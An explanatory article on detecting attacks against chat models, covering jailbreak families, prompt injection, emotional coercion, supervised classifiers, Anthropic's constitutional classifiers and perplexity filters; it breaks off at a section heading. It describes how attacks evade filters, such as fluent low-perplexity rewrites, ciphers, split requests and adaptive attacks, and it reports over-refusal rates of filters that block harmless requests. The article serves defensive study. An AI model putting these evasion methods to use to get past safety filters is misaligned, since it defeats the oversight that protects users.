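# Detecting jailbreaks, emotional coercion and polymorphic attacks on AI systems with anomaly detectors and GAN discriminators

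## What does it mean to detect an attack prompt?

Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. An attack prompt is text that someone writes to get around that training, or to take over an application built on the model. A detector is a separate check that tries to recognise such text, usually so the system can block it.

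Most detectors learn from known attacks, but attackers keep changing what they write, so researchers have looked for detectors that depend less on a fixed collection of examples. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary prompts look like and flags those that differ. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) trains against a second network that keeps producing new examples for it to classify.

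### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This gives the model broad abilities, some of them unwelcome. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual next steps (NIST, 2025). Developers first fine-tune the model on a smaller set of good example answers. People then compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

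Refusal can enter at the fine-tuning stage. Developers add harmful prompts to the ordinary ones and pair each harmful prompt with a refusal. For a prompt x and a target answer y of n tokens, training then lowers the quantity

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. The quantity falls as the target answer becomes more probable, so the model comes to imitate the refusals along with everything else. A few examples go a long way. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts.

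The model can learn shallow cues from those examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces unnecessary refusals to cues in the wording of the training prompts, including some cues unrelated to harm. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a model may refuse because it resembles a question about shooting a person. Wording can also lead a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model refused a blunt question about igniting pyrotechnics but fully answered the same question when it was phrased in technical terms.

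For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 and both based on the model's answer. A helpful but plainly unsafe answer gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a good reward. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this change made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three other ways of training refusal, on open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None of the three spread refusal across many components of the model while also fully preserving general ability and keeping refusal easy to correct.

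### Why refusal still fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the two standard explanations. To illustrate both with a harmless example, suppose a bookshop runs a chat model that its developer trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. A customer might ask the bookshop's model to play a retired detective who reminisces about the case in a bedtime story. Training to follow instructions and stay in character favours telling the ending, so the model may reveal it despite also being trained to refuse.

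The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. If the customer asks in Morse code for the ending, the model may understand the question. But if it was only trained to refuse questions in plain English, it may not have learned to refuse this one.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on each principle and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack so that they no longer worked against refusal, the model produced nothing forbidden, which supported the first principle. Even so, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two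 principles as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still understand poorly.

The success rates apply to models from 2023. Newer models refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably, but Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. Their experiments used two small open models, so the strongest systems may be vulnerable to a different degree. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. This argument has held up better than the success rates, and it applies directly to detectors. A text filter that cannot read Morse code will miss a request in Morse code that the model can read.

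### Four names for attack prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something it has been trained to refuse for safety reasons. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who wants an answer to a request P that the model would refuse, and so submits a modified version, P′. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts these modifications into seven families, including role play, false claims of special privileges, persuasion and disguised spelling. The classification is based partly on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model, using an average of about three attack prompts per conversation.

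Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to override those of the application's developer. A user can do this directly, or an attacker can do it indirectly by planting the instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction because models receive the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them.

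Emotional coercion means pressing a model to comply through distress, guilt, threats, flattery or a claimed relationship. A customer of the bookshop might write that a dying aunt longs to know who did it, and that only a heartless machine would refuse to tell her. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) describe such tactics with categories from research on abusive relationships, including threats, affection that disguises control as care, and exploiting the target's concern for others. They argue that training on human ratings teaches a model to seek approval, which makes it vulnerable to prompts that present refusal as a betrayal. This is another form of competing objectives. Their evidence is a close reading of a single jailbreak document, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. In *PrompTrend* (2025), emotional role play, persona appeals and similar techniques succeeded in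 4.9% of trials, against 2.7% for two kinds of encoding. The first group mixes emotion with personas, so the figure does not isolate the effect of emotion.

A polymorphic attack changes its wording or encoding from one attempt to the next while keeping the same aim. The term comes from malware research. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) explains that polymorphic code encrypts the same program under changing keys, while metamorphic code rewrites the program itself. Applied to prompts, "polymorphic" covers both re-encoding and rewording. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses "prompt-rewriting attacks" for much the same thing, while *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) uses "polymorphic prompt" for a defence. According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), attack wording varies so much that detectors trained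 on a limited range of attacks can hardly cover it all.

These names overlap because each describes a different aspect of an attack. Suppose someone hides text in online book reviews, which the bookshop's model reads when customers ask for recommendations. The text pleads for the ending on behalf of the dying aunt, with different wording on every page. It is a prompt injection because it reaches the model through the reviews, a jailbreak because of its aim, and emotional coercion because of its method. The changes in wording also make it part of a polymorphic attack, which nobody could tell from one review alone.

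Researchers define "jailbreak" differently. NIST reserves the term for attacks by the system's main user, which would exclude the hidden review. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak whenever it bypasses an explicit safety policy, but not when it merely redirects a permitted task. The second definition suits detection better, since a forbidden answer does the same damage however the request arrived. The categories also overlap, so a test set labeled "jailbreak" may contain many emotional appeals or almost none. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that a detector catches emotional coercion, unless the researchers report results for each type of attack.

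### What a detector receives and returns

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes a detector as a function that takes some content from the system and returns "allow" or "block". The content can be the prompt's text, which can be checked before the model does any work. It can also be the model's answer, which the detector can check directly for harmful content, however innocent the prompt seemed, but only once the model has written something. Some detectors read the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a request over several turns that each look harmless.

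A fourth source is inside the model. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but together they carry information about what the model will do next. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict from hidden states whether a model would refuse. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant b to give a score w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. This method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that reaches a model through another firm's service can't use it.

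Most detectors give each prompt a score, which is higher the more the prompt looks like an attack. The system then blocks every prompt that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more prompts from innocent users.

Setting a detector's threshold does not require any attack prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, scored 200 benign prompts and set each detector's threshold so that 5% of them, or ten prompts, would raise an alarm. With so few prompts, sampling error means the true false-alarm rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

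### Three ways to learn a score

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attack or benign. Training adjusts the classifier until it gives attacks high scores and benign prompts low ones. It can become very good at recognising the attacks in its training set and others like them, but it is more likely to miss an attack that resembles none of them.

An anomaly detector learns only from benign prompts. It models what is normal, for example how the hidden states of ordinary prompts cluster, and scores a new prompt by its distance from that norm. In principle, it can flag an attack that nobody has seen before. But how unusual a prompt is doesn't reliably show whether it is malicious. The detector may flag a harmless question in a rare language and miss a jailbreak in fluent, everyday English.

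A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator learns to produce artificial examples that fool the discriminator, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's score therefore separates real examples from generated ones. Whether it also separates benign prompts from malicious ones depends on what the real examples were and what the generator learned to make.

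Papers often use "anomaly detection" for systems that learned from labelled attacks, which makes them supervised classifiers. Giarrusso and colleagues, for instance, list anomaly detectors among the common parts of a guardrail, then describe the detectors in use as typically trained classifiers or language models fine-tuned on safety data. A detector's training data indicates its type more reliably than its name does, though some detectors fall between the two types. Zhang and colleagues fit their detector to benign prompts and give it no jailbreaks, but they allow it a small set of openly harmful requests as reference points.

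### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a researcher tests a detector on 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 5/100, or 5%. Some papers instead give the true negative rate, which is one minus the FPR, or 95%. A TPR means little without the FPR, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. The FPR depends on which benign prompts the researcher chose. Many detectors wrongly flag harmless questions more often when they contain words associated with harm. Zhang and colleagues call these pseudo-malicious prompts. The even split between attacks and benign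 prompts is for convenience in testing, as attacks are much rarer in most real traffic.

Both rates change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The test above contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The 90 flagged attacks all scored higher than the 95 benign prompts that passed, so 8,550 pairs are in the right order. The 10 missed attacks all scored lower than the 5 false alarms, so 50 pairs are in the wrong order. The table does not determine the order of the other 1,400, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.855 to 0.995. Detectors with the same TPR and FPR at one threshold can therefore have quite different AUROCs, and a high AUROC does not show how many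 attacks get through at the threshold in use.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed, and it depends on the model as well as the detector. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed against the unprotected model, its ASR is 40%. If the detector misses 10 of the 100 and 4 of those succeed, the ASR of the protected system is 4%. Zhang and colleagues estimate this figure as ASR × (1 − TPR), which here gives 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. The estimate assumes that attacks the detector misses are as likely as the rest to succeed against the model. If all 10 succeeded, the true figure would be 10%.

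Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues counted any answer that addressed the forbidden request, even if it was inaccurate or useless. A stricter test would give a lower ASR for the same attacks on the same model.

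## How far does a classifier trained on known jailbreaks get?

A supervised classifier depends on new jailbreaks resembling old ones, and they often do because attackers reuse a fairly small stock of techniques. With enough examples, a classifier catches most jailbreaks from the same sources as its training data, but it can miss most jailbreaks from other sources. Companies still use supervised classifiers to guard major chat systems, so an anomaly detector or a GAN discriminator is worth adding only if it outperforms them or catches attacks they miss.

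### The patterns that jailbreaks share

The conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected from students show how often each family of techniques occurs. The researchers labelled every technique in a conversation, so many conversations count in more than one row:

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or sets the request in a story | 696 | 15.1% |
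| Conflicting goals | Adds instructions that compete with the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, pleads or threatens | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Prepares the ground with false premises, made-up examples or earlier turns | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
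| Privilege escalation | Claims special permission | 100 | 11.0% |

For comparison, students who used no technique succeeded in 6.4% of 110 conversations. The differences between the families are harder to interpret because two of the rates rest on 11 and 13 successes, most attacks combined several techniques, and one of the nine tasks was much easier than the rest. The only target was a model with 7 billion parameters. A larger model that reads codes more fluently might be more vulnerable to encoding, which had the lowest success rate here. The persuasion row combines emotional appeals and threats with logical argument, so it gives no separate rate for emotional coercion.

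Role play and fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations, so a classifier that recognised little else could still score fairly well on a similar test set.

Describing known attack patterns in a model's instructions can help it detect jailbreaks even if it wasn't trained to do so. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. The test contained no benign conversations, so part of the gain could come from GPT-5 flagging more conversations of any kind.

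### How a prompt becomes a verdict

A classifier works on numbers, so the prompt first has to be turned into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Like a chat model, an embedding model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers adjust according to the surrounding tokens. The word "case" therefore gets different numbers in a message about a crime than in one about luggage. The model then combines the lists into one, for example by averaging them. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the customer's request that the bookshop's model play a retired detective would have an embedding close to that of a request to play a retired policeman.

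In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) passed such embeddings to a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the 212th number in the embedding is above 0.3, and then classifies the prompt as "jailbreak" or "benign". Training selects the tests that best separate the two groups. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the prompts, using random subsets of the numbers, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The score is the share of trees that classify the prompt as "jailbreak". Their best forests had 100 trees, each with at most 20 tests in a row.

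Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, got their best results by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model that reads text but does not write it. In a typical set-up, a final layer converts BERT's representation h of the prompt into a probability that the prompt is a jailbreak:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training lowers −log p for every jailbreak and −log(1 − p) for every benign prompt. It adjusts BERT's 110 million parameters as well as w and b, so the representation changes to bring out whatever distinguishes jailbreaks. A random forest instead uses an existing embedding trained for another purpose, usually search. The forest takes less compute to retrain, which is useful when attacks keep changing.

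### One detector on three test sets

Galinkin and Sablotny assembled 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from a collection of prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. They trained their detectors on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

They ranked detectors by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. Their best random forest scored 0.83. A simpler method, which compares each prompt with the most similar known examples, scored 0.79. The best publicly available detector, Meta's PromptGuard, scored 0.45, mainly because it flagged many benign prompts.

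The researchers then ran the same detectors on two public datasets:

| Test set | Random forest: TPR | Random forest: FPR | PromptGuard: TPR | PromptGuard: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 78.1% | 0.9% | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 50.7% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.2% | 81.3% | 2.0% |

JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny considered the most realistic of the three, comes from the same collection as most of their training jailbreaks, so the forest had probably been trained on many of the test prompts. The forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, a more independent test made up of conversations between users and chatbots. Its FPR also fell, which suggests the threshold was too strict for these prompts. A second forest, which used a different embedding model, caught 70% of the ToxicChat jailbreaks with an FPR of 4.6%.

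PromptGuard's TPR was steadier, but its FPR ranged from 2% to 51%. A company would have to test either detector on its own traffic to know what error rates to expect.

### Hiding a strategy from the classifier

Hawkins and colleagues used the same collection of shared jailbreaks, together with 78 from another study. To add variety, they translated prompts into Spanish and back and replaced words with synonyms. They then averaged each method's results over 30 random divisions of the data into training and test prompts:

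| Method | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.3% | 0.997 |
| Word frequencies with a forest of randomised trees | 95.7% | 0.986 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 84.8% | 0.954 |
| Unmodified BERT embeddings with logistic regression | 81.0% | 0.912 |

BERT's accuracy of 98.4% implies an FPR of about 1.6%. These scores may be somewhat inflated. Hawkins and colleagues describe no step to keep altered copies of the same prompt from appearing in both the training and test data, so BERT may have been tested partly on prompts it had been trained on. Word frequencies also gave a strong result, which suggests that the jailbreaks in this collection share a distinctive vocabulary.

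Galinkin and Sablotny had suggested that a separate embedding model and classifier work better than fine-tuning, but Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked much better. Galinkin and Sablotny compared their own forests with public detectors that other people had fine-tuned on other data, so they could not isolate the effect of the method. Hawkins and colleagues' evidence is better on this point because they trained every method on the same data.

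Their more important experiment tested BERT on strategies missing from its training data. They trained classifiers to recognise jailbreak strategies and used them to label the prompts that nobody had labelled by hand. Then, for each of five strategies, they removed every prompt that used it, trained BERT on the rest, and tested it on the removed prompts along with benign ones.

BERT caught all the prompts that told the model to act as a superior model or to enter a privileged mode. It caught 96% of character role play, 96% of prompts that simulated a jailbroken model, and 92% of ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. Ethical appeals had the largest drop, about six percentage points from the 98.3% on familiar strategies. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this drop to ethical appeals being the least like the other strategies.

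This result is encouraging, but it is only a mild test of how well a classifier handles new attacks. Three of the five strategies belong to the same family, so removing one of them left similar strategies in the training data. The strategy labels were only a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of a "removed" strategy probably stayed in. There were also just ten hand-labelled ethical appeals. Every prompt came from the same few sources, whereas the random forest failed on ToxicChat, where the prompts came from a different source.

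Hawkins and colleagues also looked for words that set jailbreaks apart. Jailbreaks and benign prompts both mentioned ChatGPT, but jailbreaks more often mentioned its maker, OpenAI, and used words such as "ethics" and "guidelines". The researchers call this explicit reflexivity, meaning that the prompt refers to the model itself, its developer or the rules the model is supposed to follow. The cue is present when a bookshop customer tells the model that its developer's rules no longer apply, but a detector that relied on it would miss a customer who asks for a bedtime story about the case. It might also flag someone who innocently asks which company made the chatbot. The researchers suggest reflexivity as a signal for future detectors but have not tested a detector built on it.

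To give a classifier more informative input, *GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) represents a prompt as a network of words linked by grammar, word order and a language model's attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. This raised F1 from 66.4% to 99.8% on jailbreaks from a tool called LLM-Fuzzer. But LLM-Fuzzer makes its prompts by altering and recombining a small set of existing jailbreaks, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that tool. The classifier can also mark which words in a prompt look malicious, with an F1 of 74–91%.

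In a narrow application, a classifier can catch most jailbreaks using a few readable features. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied medical students talking to simulated patients. Their system rates each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task, and a random forest uses the four ratings to classify the message. On 11 conversations held out from training, it caught 50 of 61 jailbreak messages and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 others. A supervisor can see which rating caused an alarm. But the study counts off-task and unprofessional messages as jailbreaks, so the method would not transfer directly to a general chatbot, where most topics are allowed.

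### Filters around a whole system

The studies above test a classifier by itself. In a deployed system, a jailbreak has to pass any filter on the prompt, get the model to answer, and then pass any filter on the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested this whole sequence with ten published attacks, seven language models and six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic.

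The researchers found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack technique. One automated attack, TAP, succeeded in 98% of cases against the unprotected Mistral-7B model. When filters were added, 28% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter at both stages, 8% passed Meta's LlamaGuard and 1% passed o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers used as a filter. Across all the attacks and models, o3 let through at most 9% of attempts, LlamaGuard up to 48% and OpenAI's moderation filter up to 81%. These figures include attempts that would have failed to get a harmful answer anyway, so the share that would succeed is often lower.

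The harmless requests show what this protection costs. Xin and colleagues ran the filters on both halves of their pairs, without any jailbreak technique:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged (TPR) | Harmless requests flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

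PromptGuard flagged every prompt, including the harmless ones, so it is less impressive that at least one of the six filters caught each attack. A company that blocked every prompt flagged by any of the filters would have blocked every harmless request in this test. The finding is still mostly true without PromptGuard because of o3, but o3 wrongly flagged one in seven harmless requests. It also took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds.

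The researchers chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so most ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. For example, filters wrongly flagged a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Historians, doctors and novelists make harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as part of their ordinary work.

The attacks in the main experiment did not take the filters into account. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues let TAP adapt to OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against the filtered system rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds per attack rose from about 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes. But an extra round or two is a small obstacle to an automated attacker who can keep trying, unless the system also limits or bans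 users who repeatedly trigger the filter.

### Making training data from written rules

Collections of shared jailbreaks contain only what people have already tried and posted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead generates most of its classifiers' training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. Anthropic's 2025 post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

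A language model without safety training then writes many questions for each category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks automatically. They also add ordinary harmless questions to reduce false alarms. Each example takes its label from its category, so people don't have to label them one by one. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new data.

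Anthropic trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. The user can therefore start reading before the answer is finished.

The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. Some 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it too strict to use.

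An improved version was much more practical. With a set of rules about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, including on techniques that the researchers had left out of its training data. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

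In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system. It reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and that the system withstood their attacks for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader gave participants an advantage over real attackers by telling them whether their answers were detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, though in normal use it could have responded to successful attacks.

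### The 2026 successor

Later testing exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or that disguise the answer so that it makes sense only alongside the question. These tricks also make the model's answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

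The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, so they added a cheap first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear classifier that reads Claude's own hidden states. Because Claude computes these anyway, the check is almost free. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores:

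final score = 0.55 × hidden-state score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by counting high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
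| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with hidden states | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version needs far less extra computing, about 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic. The company also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, to 0.05%, but this compares it with the 0.38-point increase measured for the original system in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

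The gain in robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the jailbreak rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version or the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did find some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

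These are still the strongest published results for supervised classifiers in this comparison, but they come from a narrow task. The rules in these tests cover weapons capable of mass harm, which few users ask about. A general filter such as LlamaGuard has to judge violence, fraud, sexual content and much else. Requests on these subjects are far more common, and the harmless ones are more similar to the harmful ones. LlamaGuard's false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.05% even if Anthropic had built it by the same method.

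## Can unusual text reveal an attack?

The classifiers above learn from examples of attacks. Other detectors need few or no labelled attacks. They measure how improbable a prompt is to a language model, or how the model begins to answer it, and flag values that ordinary prompts rarely produce. These detectors catch machine-made gibberish very well, but each misses some attacks, and a filter for improbable text can rate some jailbreaks as safer than ordinary prompts.

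### Measuring how improbable a text is

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Multiplying the n probabilities, taking the nth root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same number. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had four equally likely options.

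Here are two four-token texts with invented probabilities:

| Text | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The butler did it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 4.0 |
| The of lamp seven | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.000000001 | 178 |

A filter that blocks everything above 50 would stop the garbled text and allow the ordinary text. It is a simple anomaly detector because its threshold can be set using only benign prompts.

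However, improbable text is often harmless. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typing error raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does.

### Why a short window helps

An average over a long prompt can hide a garbled ending. Suppose that 90 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 4 come before 10 garbled tokens with a perplexity of 178. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

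exp(0.9 × log 4 + 0.1 × log 178) ≈ 5.8,

which a harmless question on an unfamiliar subject could easily reach. A filter that checks ten tokens at a time would find a window with a perplexity of 178.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a ten-token window of this kind to look for tampering in models' answers, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of untampered answers. The same design works for prompts. But a 100-token prompt contains 91 overlapping windows, any of which can raise a false alarm, so the designer has to set the threshold using the highest window score in each benign prompt. Even then, a bookshop customer who pastes in an ISBN may trigger the filter, because a model can't predict most of the digits.

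*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* narrows the check to single tokens and considers their context. This can show which part of a prompt looks suspicious.

### From gibberish to fluent attacks

Perplexity filters became popular in 2023 as a response to GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The strings usually look like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of such prompts and found it was extremely high. But false alarms were a serious problem when they tested many kinds of ordinary prompt. Their second detector was therefore a supervised classifier, trained on both perplexity and the number of tokens with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. They included length because a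 garbled ending raises the overall perplexity less in a long prompt.

Attackers responded by writing more fluently. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks. It also notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a company that changes the model behind its filter needs a new threshold.

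Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, show how much the type of attack matters. They tested a perplexity filter and a detector of their own on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of three open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models:

| Attack | Perplexity | Chen and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
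| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.71–0.999 |
| Readable prompts from a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 0.70–0.82 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Prompts rewritten by another language model (PAIR; four models only) | 0.11–0.32 | 0.90–0.996 |
| Conversations in cipher | 0.01–0.03 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hand-written, using competing objectives | 0.49–0.53 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Hand-written, using mismatched generalization | 0.68–0.69 | 0.79–0.95 |

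An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacks usually had lower perplexity than the benign prompts. The cipher prompts, for instance, share a fixed format and worked examples, which makes much of their text predictable. The benign prompts in these tests also had fairly high perplexity.

Scores for individual hand-written jailbreaks differ even more than the averages do. On Llama 2 7B, the researchers tested 28 templates, each a fixed text wrapped around different harmful requests. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.999 for a simple letter-substitution code and 0.990 for text without vowels. It scored 0.52 for one well-known role-play template and 0.43 for another. It scored only 0.007 for a template that discourages refusals and 0.003 for one that combines several techniques.

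A filter that flagged unusually predictable text instead would catch the last two templates but miss the letter code. A filter that flagged both extremes would still miss the role-play templates because their perplexity is ordinary.

### How confidently the answer begins

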